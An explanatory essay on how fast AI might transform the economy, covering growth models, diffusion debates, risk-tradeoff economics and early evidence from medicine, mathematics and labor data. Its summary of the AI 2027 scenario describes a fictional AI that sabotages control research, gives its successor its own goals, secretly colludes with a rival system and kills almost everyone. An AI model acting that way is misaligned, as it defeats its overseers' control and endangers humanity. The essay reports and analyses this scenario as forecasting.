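In Crafts's view, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. He adds that, judging by earlier centuries, Britain's rapid population growth should have cut real wages by about a quarter between 1770 and 1820, but they rose by 12%.

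Averages don't show what happened to particular trades. When machines made yarn cheap, handloom weavers at first had more work and better pay. Their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. But as power looms took over, weekly pay fell from 276 pence in 1805 to 75 pence in 1830, and by 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers were left. A trade that benefits from one stage of automation can lose most of its jobs and pay in the next, so a programmer who earns more with AI's help today may not still do so in ten years.

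This history is a poor guide to what would happen if AI raised productivity quickly. Wages might then rise quickly too, or workers in dozens of occupations might suffer as the weavers did, all in the same decade. Kishtainy (2025) notes in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that governments would be better equipped to respond than they were in 1830, but that they have so far left most choices about AI's direction to companies.

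### Is a third acceleration due?

The economist Robin Hanson described human economic history as a sequence of three growth rates. He estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years or so under industry. Each change multiplied the growth rate by roughly 60 to 250. A third change of that size would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

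In a study for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a single curve to world output since 10,000 BC. In his model, a larger economy grows faster because it can support more people and more invention, so each doubling tends to take less time than the last. If this continued without limit, output would become infinite in a specific year, with a median estimate of 2047. Roodman does not expect infinite output, because the model ignores natural resources. He takes the result to suggest that rapid acceleration is less far-fetched than a century of steady growth makes it seem. Since the 1970s, the world economy has grown more slowly than his curve implies.

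The larger problem is that nobody measured world output before modern times. Published estimates of the world's population in the year 1 range from about 170 million to 400 million. If the population was 450 million in 1500, it grew by 0.065% a year under the low estimate and 0.008% under the high one, an eightfold difference. Incomes are even harder to estimate, and researchers often infer them by assuming a relation between population and living standards. A curve fitted to those figures partly reproduces that assumption.

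Estimates of economic growth can be far off even when the records are good. In 1962 the standard estimate of growth in British output per worker between 1800 and 1830 was 1.3% a year, about four times the 0.31% that Crafts now uses. Growth rates for the Bronze Age, where the records are much poorer, therefore deserve little trust.

Ben Garfinkel has argued that the early data are too weak to distinguish steadily accelerating growth from one exceptional jump around the Industrial Revolution. If there was only one jump, there is no long-run pattern for AI to continue. The record does show that growth can rise to a level that earlier generations would have thought absurd. But it contains only two previous accelerations, and the date and size of the first are uncertain, so it cannot show that another is due.

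### AI as "normal technology"

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw the opposite lesson from economic history. They accept that AI may matter as much as electricity or the internet, but predict that it will take decades to transform the economy.

People often treat four steps of technological change as one. Invention produces new AI methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society, which may require new laws, habits and kinds of organization. A laboratory can make a sudden breakthrough in invention without speeding up the other steps much.

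Each step has its own obstacles. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made it less useful for catching cases that doctors had not yet noticed. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a crash can kill someone. Companies also rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge, which an AI system may have to learn separately at each one.

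Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control even of AI far more advanced than today's. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that many of the limits on an AI system lie outside it, in laws, safeguards and other people's decisions, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They think people can control AI systems without solving alignment, and write that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". For example, after automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new rules that halt trading when prices move too sharply. These rules work regardless of the trading programs' objectives.

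Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far surpass people at most real-world tasks, as it has at chess. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, replies that human brains evolved for life on the African savanna, with no pressure to reach the highest possible ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends much more on tools, including AI, than on biology. That answer works as long as people with AI do better than AI alone, which is generally no longer the case in chess.

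Another weakness of the argument about control is that limits outside an AI system last only while people choose to keep them. The competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe could lead people to remove those limits without any AI system having to overcome them.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis since 2025. At first they barely discussed recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, because they thought outside bottlenecks would keep it from leading to superintelligence. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying in *What will be left for us to work on?* that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously and that the framework holds "unless and until" something like it breaks the pattern. That November the two founded a research organization with Rishi Bommasani to study the bottlenecks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026),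 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect the speed of human and organizational change to set the pace, but they also call for serious reform of institutions.

### How fast AI is spreading

Critics reply that the delay should be shorter for AI than it was for steam and electricity. A factory owner switching to electricity had to buy motors, wire the building and eventually replace the building itself, whereas people can use a new AI model on their phones the day a company releases it. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) concludes that people and firms have taken up chatbots much faster than earlier kinds of computing.

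Generative AI has spread faster than personal computers did. About 40% of American adults had used it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. ChatGPT had about 100 million users two months after its release, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. More than a billion people now use AI of some kind.

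But a personal computer cost thousands of dollars and people who bought one tended to use it a lot, while trying a chatbot is free. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the 40% of adults who used generative AI in August 2024 used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the difference as "deployment is not diffusion". In a 2024 survey, 12% of US doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11% the year before.

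Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the economists who ran the 2024 survey, estimated that the share of American working hours spent using generative AI rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025. If the share keeps growing by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach half of all working hours in about 21 years, close to the roughly 20 years electric motors took to go from less than 5% of factory power to half. If it instead keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach half in about five years. Nine months of data are too few to show which path AI is on.

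Observers describe the spread of generative AI in opposite ways. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a historian's talk from November 2026 published by How to Think About Technology, calls it so ordinary that it is boring.

AI could spread faster than earlier technologies because it can help install itself. Unlike a steam engine, which could not redesign a mill, an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records and teach employees how to use it. Since AI agents can already rewrite very large programs, they could also replace some of the old software that holds companies back. AI products can also make some of the learning unnecessary. Before August 2025, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its slower "thinking" models on a given day. OpenAI then made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use of those models rose sharply.

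Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the hardest obstacles are legal and political. American air traffic controllers still depend on technology from the mid-20th century, although the problems this causes are obvious, and better software alone would not change that. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models, which suggests that installing AI still takes a lot of human work. AI will probably spread fastest where one person can decide to use it and a mistake does little harm, and slowest in hospitals, courts and power grids. Even if the average delay is shorter than electricity's 40 years, important parts of the economy could stay almost unchanged for decades.

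Slow diffusion would delay AI's benefits more reliably than its dangers. Curing a disease requires trials, factories and doctors, but a criminal could use AI to design a weapon before the technology is widely adopted. An AI company can also use a new system in its own research before releasing it to customers. Decades of gradual adoption would give institutions time to adapt to lost jobs and new products, but would provide much less protection against a catastrophe that begins with one user or one laboratory.

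## Economic models and scenarios of a rapid transition

Economists' estimates of AI's future effect vary enormously. In the lowest, AI would add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while in the highest, the world economy would double every two or three years. Economists disagree mostly about how much human work AI will replace, and especially about whether it will replace researchers.

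### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, who shared that year's Nobel prize in economics. The paper starts from the standard result that making some tasks cheaper raises total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labor and capital, by those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving.

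Acemoglu starts with an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy. Much of that work would cost more to automate than to leave to people. A study of computer vision found that automation would be cost-effective for only about 23% of the tasks the technology could do, so he multiplies 20% by 23% to get a 4.6% share of tasks.

Acemoglu estimates the cost saving by averaging the results of two kinds of experiment. AI saved about 14% of labor costs in customer support and 40% in writing tasks, an average of 27%. Labor makes up a little over half of the total cost of such tasks, so the saving on the total is about 14.4%. Multiplying this by the 4.6% of tasks he expects AI to affect gives a total productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, usually rounded to 0.7%. He expects GDP to rise somewhat more, by around 1%, because companies would also invest in new equipment.

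The result depends heavily on the assumption that only 23% of the tasks AI could affect are profitable to automate. If all of them were, the gain would be 2.9%. If AI also saved 60% of labor costs instead of 27%, the gain would be 6.4%. The 23% looks out of date, because it reflects what AI cost when it was estimated. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the price of running a language model of a given ability fell about 500-fold in less than three years.

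Even 6.4% over ten years is far from explosive growth. The method cannot produce explosive growth, because it assumes that each task becomes cheaper only once. The high forecasts depend on AI transforming science, a possibility that Acemoglu leaves out and thinks unlikely to matter much within ten years.

### How growth could become explosive

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, reviews the case for economic growth about ten times as fast as today's, or roughly 30% a year. At that rate, an economy doubles in less than three years.

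The main argument in economic models of a rapid transition starts from a limit on ordinary growth. A company that doubles both its workers and its machines can roughly double its output. A country can build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine has fewer people to run it and adds less output. If AI can do all the work that people do, this limit disappears. A country could then use its output to build more AI workers, whose output would pay for still more.

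Suppose each dollar's worth of AI systems and machines produces 50 cents of output a year. If people reinvest a fifth of that, they add 10 cents' worth of new equipment for each dollar's worth they already have. If 5 cents' worth wears out, the economy grows by 5% a year. That is fast for a rich country but not explosive, and the rate stays constant as long as technology does.

If AI also did the research, technology would improve too. Suppose better technology doubles what each dollar of equipment produces. People then add 20 cents of equipment for every dollar they already have and lose 5 cents, so growth rises to 15%. Another doubling raises it to 35%. A larger economy can run more AI researchers, who improve technology further, so growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. Ideas get harder to find, but in this model that only delays the acceleration, because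 the number of researchers grows with the economy.

Explosive growth in these models requires AI to replace people almost completely, in both production and research. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that it was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labor, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

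### How a few human tasks could hold growth down

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones show that if AI replaces people in most tasks but not all, growth depends mainly on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. Farming is a historical example. Machines made farm work so productive that food became cheap and farming shrank to about 1% of the American economy, so further improvements in farming add very little to American growth.

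Suppose a product costs $100 to make, of which $90 pays for tasks that AI can do and $10 for tasks that only people can do. If AI cuts the cost of its tasks to a tenth, the product costs $19, and the same resources can make about five times as many. If AI cuts the cost of its tasks to a hundredth of the original, the product costs $10.90, and output can rise about ninefold. Even if AI does its tasks for free, the product still costs $10, so output can rise no more than tenfold.

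People would do well in this economy. When AI's tasks become 100 times cheaper, the tasks people still do account for 92% of the product's cost, up from 10% before. However, the example assumes that workers who lost their old jobs can move into the remaining ones.

The ceiling on output rises whenever AI takes over more human tasks. If AI takes over half of the remaining tasks every ten years, the ceiling doubles every ten years, which allows growth of about 7% a year. Automation can therefore continue forever and produce fast but steady growth. Explosive growth requires AI to take over the last essential tasks, or people to find ways to do without them.

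The two models share many conclusions, and Aghion et al. also describe conditions under which growth would explode. Whether it does depends mainly on whether any essential human tasks remain. Some might remain because people prefer a human nurse or because the law requires a human judge. A preference for human nurses would limit the growth of nursing, but it is less clear that it would limit the growth of chip factories.

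### What AI companies' spending implies

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask how much more productive AI would have to become for investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to break even. This approach doesn't require predicting which tasks AI will take over. The five companies' combined capital expenditure was $155 billion in 2022.

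Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment lasts about four years, so a quarter of it wears out each year, and that the $155 billion that companies spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. On these assumptions, the companies owned four times that amount, or $620 billion of equipment. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the companies will spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027.

Suppose the companies want *M* times as much equipment as before. In the first year they replace what has worn out and buy all the additional equipment. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Total spending is then:

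620 × (0.25 + (*M* − 1) + 0.75 × *M*) = 2,452

The solution is *M* = 2.7. In the model, the amount of equipment that companies want rises in proportion to its productivity, so the companies are behaving as if productivity in the AI sector had risen 2.7-fold.

The AI sector produced only about 3% of US output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as productive adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. This gain is already several times Acemoglu's figure and arrives sooner. Wachter and Wachter then allow for further booms of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in each of 2029 and 2030.

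| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Added to GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The probability-weighted average of the three is about 26%. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chances to represent the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a boom will happen, rather than estimating them. The 20% and 58% depend on that choice, while the 2.7 comes from spending data.

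For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use the stock market. They assume that investors require a return of 8% after inflation. Dividends on large American companies are about 1% of share prices, so investors must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. In the model, that growth rate corresponds to a 4% chance of another boom each year. If investors required a return of only 5%, the same calculation would give dividend growth of 4%.

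Even the "singularity" scenario falls well short of what Erdil and Besiroglu mean by explosive growth. Its extra 58% over seven years is just under 7% a year, on top of normal growth. Japan's income per person grew by nearly 10% a year between 1945 and 1970, according to the historical figures Wachter and Wachter use.

The calculation reflects managers' apparent beliefs, which can be wrong. In their slides, Wachter and Wachter call the 2.7 an upper bound on the true gain if the companies are too optimistic. They point to the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers needed. They write that if the productivity boom does not come, the current spending will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

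Their estimate could also be too low. It assumes that the companies expect only to break even. If they expect large profits, they must be counting on a larger boom. It also assumes that productivity in the rest of the economy follows its usual path, so it leaves out any effect of AI on medicine or materials science. This matters most for judging the stakes, because the largest hopes for AI are about discoveries rather than the data center business.

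### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much research it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade, and argue that AI will probably do that much research.

A century of progress in a decade would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort, for two reasons. First, researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so progress ten times as fast requires about 21.5 times as many researchers. Second, ideas get harder to find, and this would happen ten times as quickly. The number of researchers has grown by about 4% a year over the past century, so it would now have to grow by 40% a year to keep up, making it 29 times larger after ten years. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives a little over 600.

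AI might increase research effort by more than any plausible number of new universities could. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running AI of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run it grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many equally capable AI systems each year. Such growth makes little difference while AI contributes almost nothing to research, but a very large difference once AI contributes as much as people do. They expect AI to reach that point within 20 years, and possibly well within ten.

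The projection does not require the 25-fold growth to continue. In the conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years after it matches human research effort. That is about a ten-million-fold increase, which the model translates into more than 300 years of progress.

The weakness of this argument is that thinking is only part of research. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however many AI systems analyze the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design much better experiments, replace some of them with simulations, and get more out of existing data. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine.

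That last reply may support their number, but it weakens the hope behind it, because a century of progress mostly in mathematics would do little for a person with cancer.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also acknowledge in a footnote that another reasonable model predicts much less acceleration. In that model, AI researchers first do the work that can be done in parallel, and more and more of the remaining work has to be done in sequence. A ten-million-fold increase in research effort then speeds up progress only about 13-fold, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Once that is included, they write, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear. Their conclusion therefore depends more on how much each additional AI researcher contributes than on how many there are.

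### Why decisions may not keep up

To show what such a decade might be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that every discovery made between 1925 and 2025 had instead been made in the ten years after 1925. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts would have walked on the Moon in 1929. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months.

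If events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a course "filled with far more risks".

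The danger comes from speeding up technology alone. If everything sped up equally, including people, the same events would happen in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare speeding up only technology to a century in which technology advanced at its normal pace but everybody was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Institutions have fixed schedules too. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer coronavirus vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, even though thousands of people were dying each week. One possible reason is a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

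MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help officials understand problems faster. But legislators would still have to read the advice, argue about it and vote. Officials would also face some decisions before AI is good enough to help, or before anyone has reason to trust it.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known description of a rapid transition is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did, and tells a month-by-month story of how that might happen. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. The group based the story on trends, feedback from more than 100 people and about 25 role-playing exercises.

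In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI that can do nearly all of its programming by early 2027. China steals the model and is then only a few months behind. OpenBrain's AI improves itself so quickly that it becomes superintelligent within about a year. Employees then find signs that it is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and one of them leaks the evidence to the press. A committee of officials and executives has to vote on whether to slow down.

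In one ending, they keep racing. The AI designs its successor to share its own goals instead of its developers', and governments and companies put it in charge of more and more because it is so capable. Robots build factories that build more robots. The American and Chinese systems negotiate a peace agreement that secretly serves only themselves, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

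In the other ending, the committee slows development and OpenBrain switches to a safer design. The new system does what people intend, although its developers have only a few months to check. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the group had tried to write a happy ending that did not depend on solving the problem so quickly, but could not find one that seemed politically realistic.

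A detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, because each added detail could turn out differently. Lifland recalled giving the particular goals that the AI develops in the story a probability of about 10% or 20%. The story is more useful as a test of whether the steps fit together, and it makes predictions that people can check. Nearly everything in it depends on the assumption that AI which automates programming can become superintelligent in about a year, and the committee would have time for many votes if that step took ten years.

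### How the authors have revised it

The title of *AI 2027* refers to the year its forecasters considered the single most likely for AGI when they published it, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Many readers took the title as a firm prediction, but the forecasters' medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were later: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035.

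*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% that summer. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both moved their median forecasts for AGI about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at long programming tasks faster than they expected.

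In a later post by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast. He expected the gain, meaning the speed multiple minus 1, to double every five months, and thought AI could replace the programmers entirely once it made them 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If it doubles every ten months instead, this takes about three and a half years, so the forecast can shift by years depending on the assumed doubling time.

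According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), by late November 2026 Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. He gave an intelligence explosion before 2029 a probability of more than 50%, while Erdil, whose review had found explosive growth plausible, gave it about 20%. Erdil's median estimate for when all work would be automated was 2040. Both agreed that society needed a serious plan, since even a 20% chance of such a change within about two years is very large.

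### How much risk is faster growth worth?

None of these growth models accounts for the risk of human extinction. Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the bottleneck model, did so in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines an AI that makes people 10% richer every year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year it is in use. People can switch it off at any time and keep their gains, and Jones asks how long they should run it.

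Another year is worthwhile as long as the extra consumption is worth more than the added risk to people's lives. Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and calls it *v*. People should keep going while:

*v* < growth rate ÷ yearly risk

In this case the right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for Americans today, based on evidence such as how much extra pay people require for dangerous work. That is below 10, so people should switch the AI on. But *v* rises as they get richer, because another car matters less to someone who already has several, while being alive to enjoy them matters more. At some point *v* reaches 10 and they should switch it off.

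How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should run it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a 33% risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken about a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never switch it on.

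The same reasoning applies to a single gamble. If *U*<sub>0</sub> is people's expected lifetime well-being without AI, and *U*<sub>1</sub> is their well-being with AI if they survive, the largest acceptable risk is:

*x* = 1 − *U*<sub>0</sub> ÷ *U*<sub>1</sub>

Suppose AI would make everyone ten times richer at once, and *v* is again 6. The largest acceptable risk of death is 28% if every doubling of consumption is worth the same, and 13% if each is worth half as much as the last. If wealth became unlimited, people should accept any risk short of certain death in the first case, but no more than 14% in the second. Economists cannot settle which case is right by studying the present, because nobody has ever been rich enough to provide the evidence.

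Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does. Extinction would take away years of life, so gaining more of them does not lose value in the same way as gaining wealth. If AI doubled everyone's remaining life and left their incomes unchanged, the formula would allow an extinction risk of up to 50%. Jones therefore finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also cures diseases.

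### How much to spend on reducing the risk

People may be able to reduce the risk from AI without giving up the technology. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones asks how much spending on AI safety would be worthwhile. He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP during the coronavirus pandemic in response to a roughly 0.3% risk of death. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

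US agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than US GDP per person. If that risk is spread over 20 years, spending about 5% of GDP a year to avoid it could be worthwhile. This calculation includes only people alive today.

The calculation also assumes that the money would remove the risk, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Jones therefore lets the effectiveness of spending vary, and finds that in most cases the best amount is at least 1% of GDP a year, or about $300 billion for the United States. Over ten years, that would cost each American a little over $9,000, which would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of death by only about 0.1 percentage points. If safety research achieved nothing, the right amount would be zero, however great the danger.

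### When to launch

Bostrom accepts far more risk than Jones does, mainly because Bostrom assumes lifespans of about 1,400 years in his 2026 paper. The harder question for Bostrom is whether to launch superintelligence now or wait until it is safer.

For people now alive, the harm from waiting a year to launch advanced AI is the deaths that occur that year, about 0.8% of the world's population. Suppose launching today has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Waiting is then worthwhile if a year of safety research would reduce that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

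The best delay then depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If it removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the first year's improvement is only 0.2 percentage points, so people should launch at once. If it removes 10% a year, they should wait about ten years. If it removes half each year, they should wait only about four, because by then little risk is left. These figures are simplified, but Bostrom's fuller models, which also account for how good life would be after the launch and people's preference for earlier benefits, behave in much the same way.

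In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until a superintelligent system is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before using it fully. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would probably learn more in a month with the real system than in a year without it, so a late pause would improve safety more than an early one.

The advice assumes that developers could stop at that point. In *AI 2027*, the committee faces much the same decision about whether to stop, with a rival a few months behind and a system that may already be working against its developers. Bostrom himself warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

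## What current AI systems show about benefit, pace and control

Bostrom and Jones had to assume how beneficial and dangerous AI would be, and the growth models relied on assumptions about how quickly AI would take over research. Researchers can now check some of these assumptions against real systems. Those systems are much weaker than the superintelligence in Bostrom's paper, so the results are better evidence about current AI than about what AI will become.

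### Breast cancer screening

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomized trials. The largest of these trials enrolled about 106,000 women in Sweden (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). Half the women had ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, an AI system sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones.

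In a breast cancer trial, screening with AI caught 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8%) without it. The totals include cancers that doctors diagnosed in the two years after screening. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). An earlier analysis of the same trial found that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

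The benefit to patients is less certain than these percentages suggest. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors found 65 more in the AI group. Screening with AI caught 76 more, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years, a difference that could easily be chance. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have stayed hidden for at least two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and early treatment may save those women's lives. Others might never have caused any harm, so those women may have had treatment they didn't need. Two years is too short to tell how many cancers were of each kind.

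AI also raises more false alarms than a human reader when it reads mammograms by itself. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of 115,973 screening cases, compared an AI system with the first human reader. The AI found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women and the human reader found 7.5, but the AI would have called back 6.5% of women for more tests, compared with 5.5% for the human reader. That is between five and six extra callbacks for each extra cancer found.

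Breast cancer kills about 670,000 people a year, roughly 1% of all deaths worldwide. Even a screening program that prevented all of these deaths would prevent only about a third as many a year as smallpox eradication did. The trial is good evidence that AI can improve a working health service, but curing most diseases would take much more than that.

### A proof about the limits of computing

In mathematics, AI has already produced results that people had sought for decades. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in the theory of computing, along with a version for the proof checker Lean.

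The conjecture is about how close an efficient method can get to the best answer. One example is splitting a large network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best split could take longer than the age of the universe, but a method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the best result. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even 88% is as hard as a class of problems that almost all experts believe have no efficient solution. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

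A proof like this shows programmers where to stop looking for better methods, and its new construction may help with other problems. Its value to people outside the field is much harder to judge.

OpenAI released many other results on the same day, and some were wrong. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Proof checkers catch errors of that kind, and OpenAI supplied checkable versions of many of its proofs. Most sciences have no equivalent tool, so a large number of AI-generated findings in biology would take people far longer to check.

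### Output and productivity

AI's measured effect on the economy is still small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centers has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or a little under $300 per American. The stock market boom that accompanied it brings the total to about 0.6%.

Furman had earlier calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). But that calculation includes imported chips, which add nothing to American output. Furman also pointed out that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, which would have helped other industries grow.

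Neither number measures how useful AI is, because building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. If AI makes work more efficient, productivity should rise, but Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large". CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of total factor productivity that leaves out the effect of running existing workers and machines harder. That measure grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour of work grew by about 2.5%. Part of the gap exists because workers had more equipment, which raises output per hour without any technical progress.

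Software is a useful place to look for larger effects, because programmers took up AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). The gap between the two would make sense if writing code used to take a little over a third of the time, AI made it 2.8 times as fast, and design, testing and approval took as long as before. Downloads did not rise to match the extra releases either, which suggests that some of the new software was not what people wanted.

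AI's test scores have risen much faster than its economic effects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye explain that test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the tests. Office jobs consist largely of tasks that are hard to grade.

### Young workers

If AI is replacing people, the effect should appear early among young workers, whose tasks are often the simplest. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment in those occupations has not noticeably fallen. Statistics Canada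 found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

These findings can all be true, because a company that expects AI to do more of its work can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses anyone. Hiring would then fall before total employment does. But companies also hire fewer beginners when interest rates rise or when they hired too many a few years earlier, and the Canadian result suggests a cause other than AI.

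AI's small effects today don't rule out larger ones later, as the slow start of steam power showed. Economic statistics would also miss some of AI's benefits, even large ones. For example, if a woman survives cancer because it was caught early, her survival adds almost nothing to GDP.

### How much AI research AI does

An intelligence explosion would begin inside AI companies, so national statistics would be a poor place to look for early signs of one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

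Coding agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives an estimated rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The averages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and The Rundown AI notes that better choices could explain some of the improvement.

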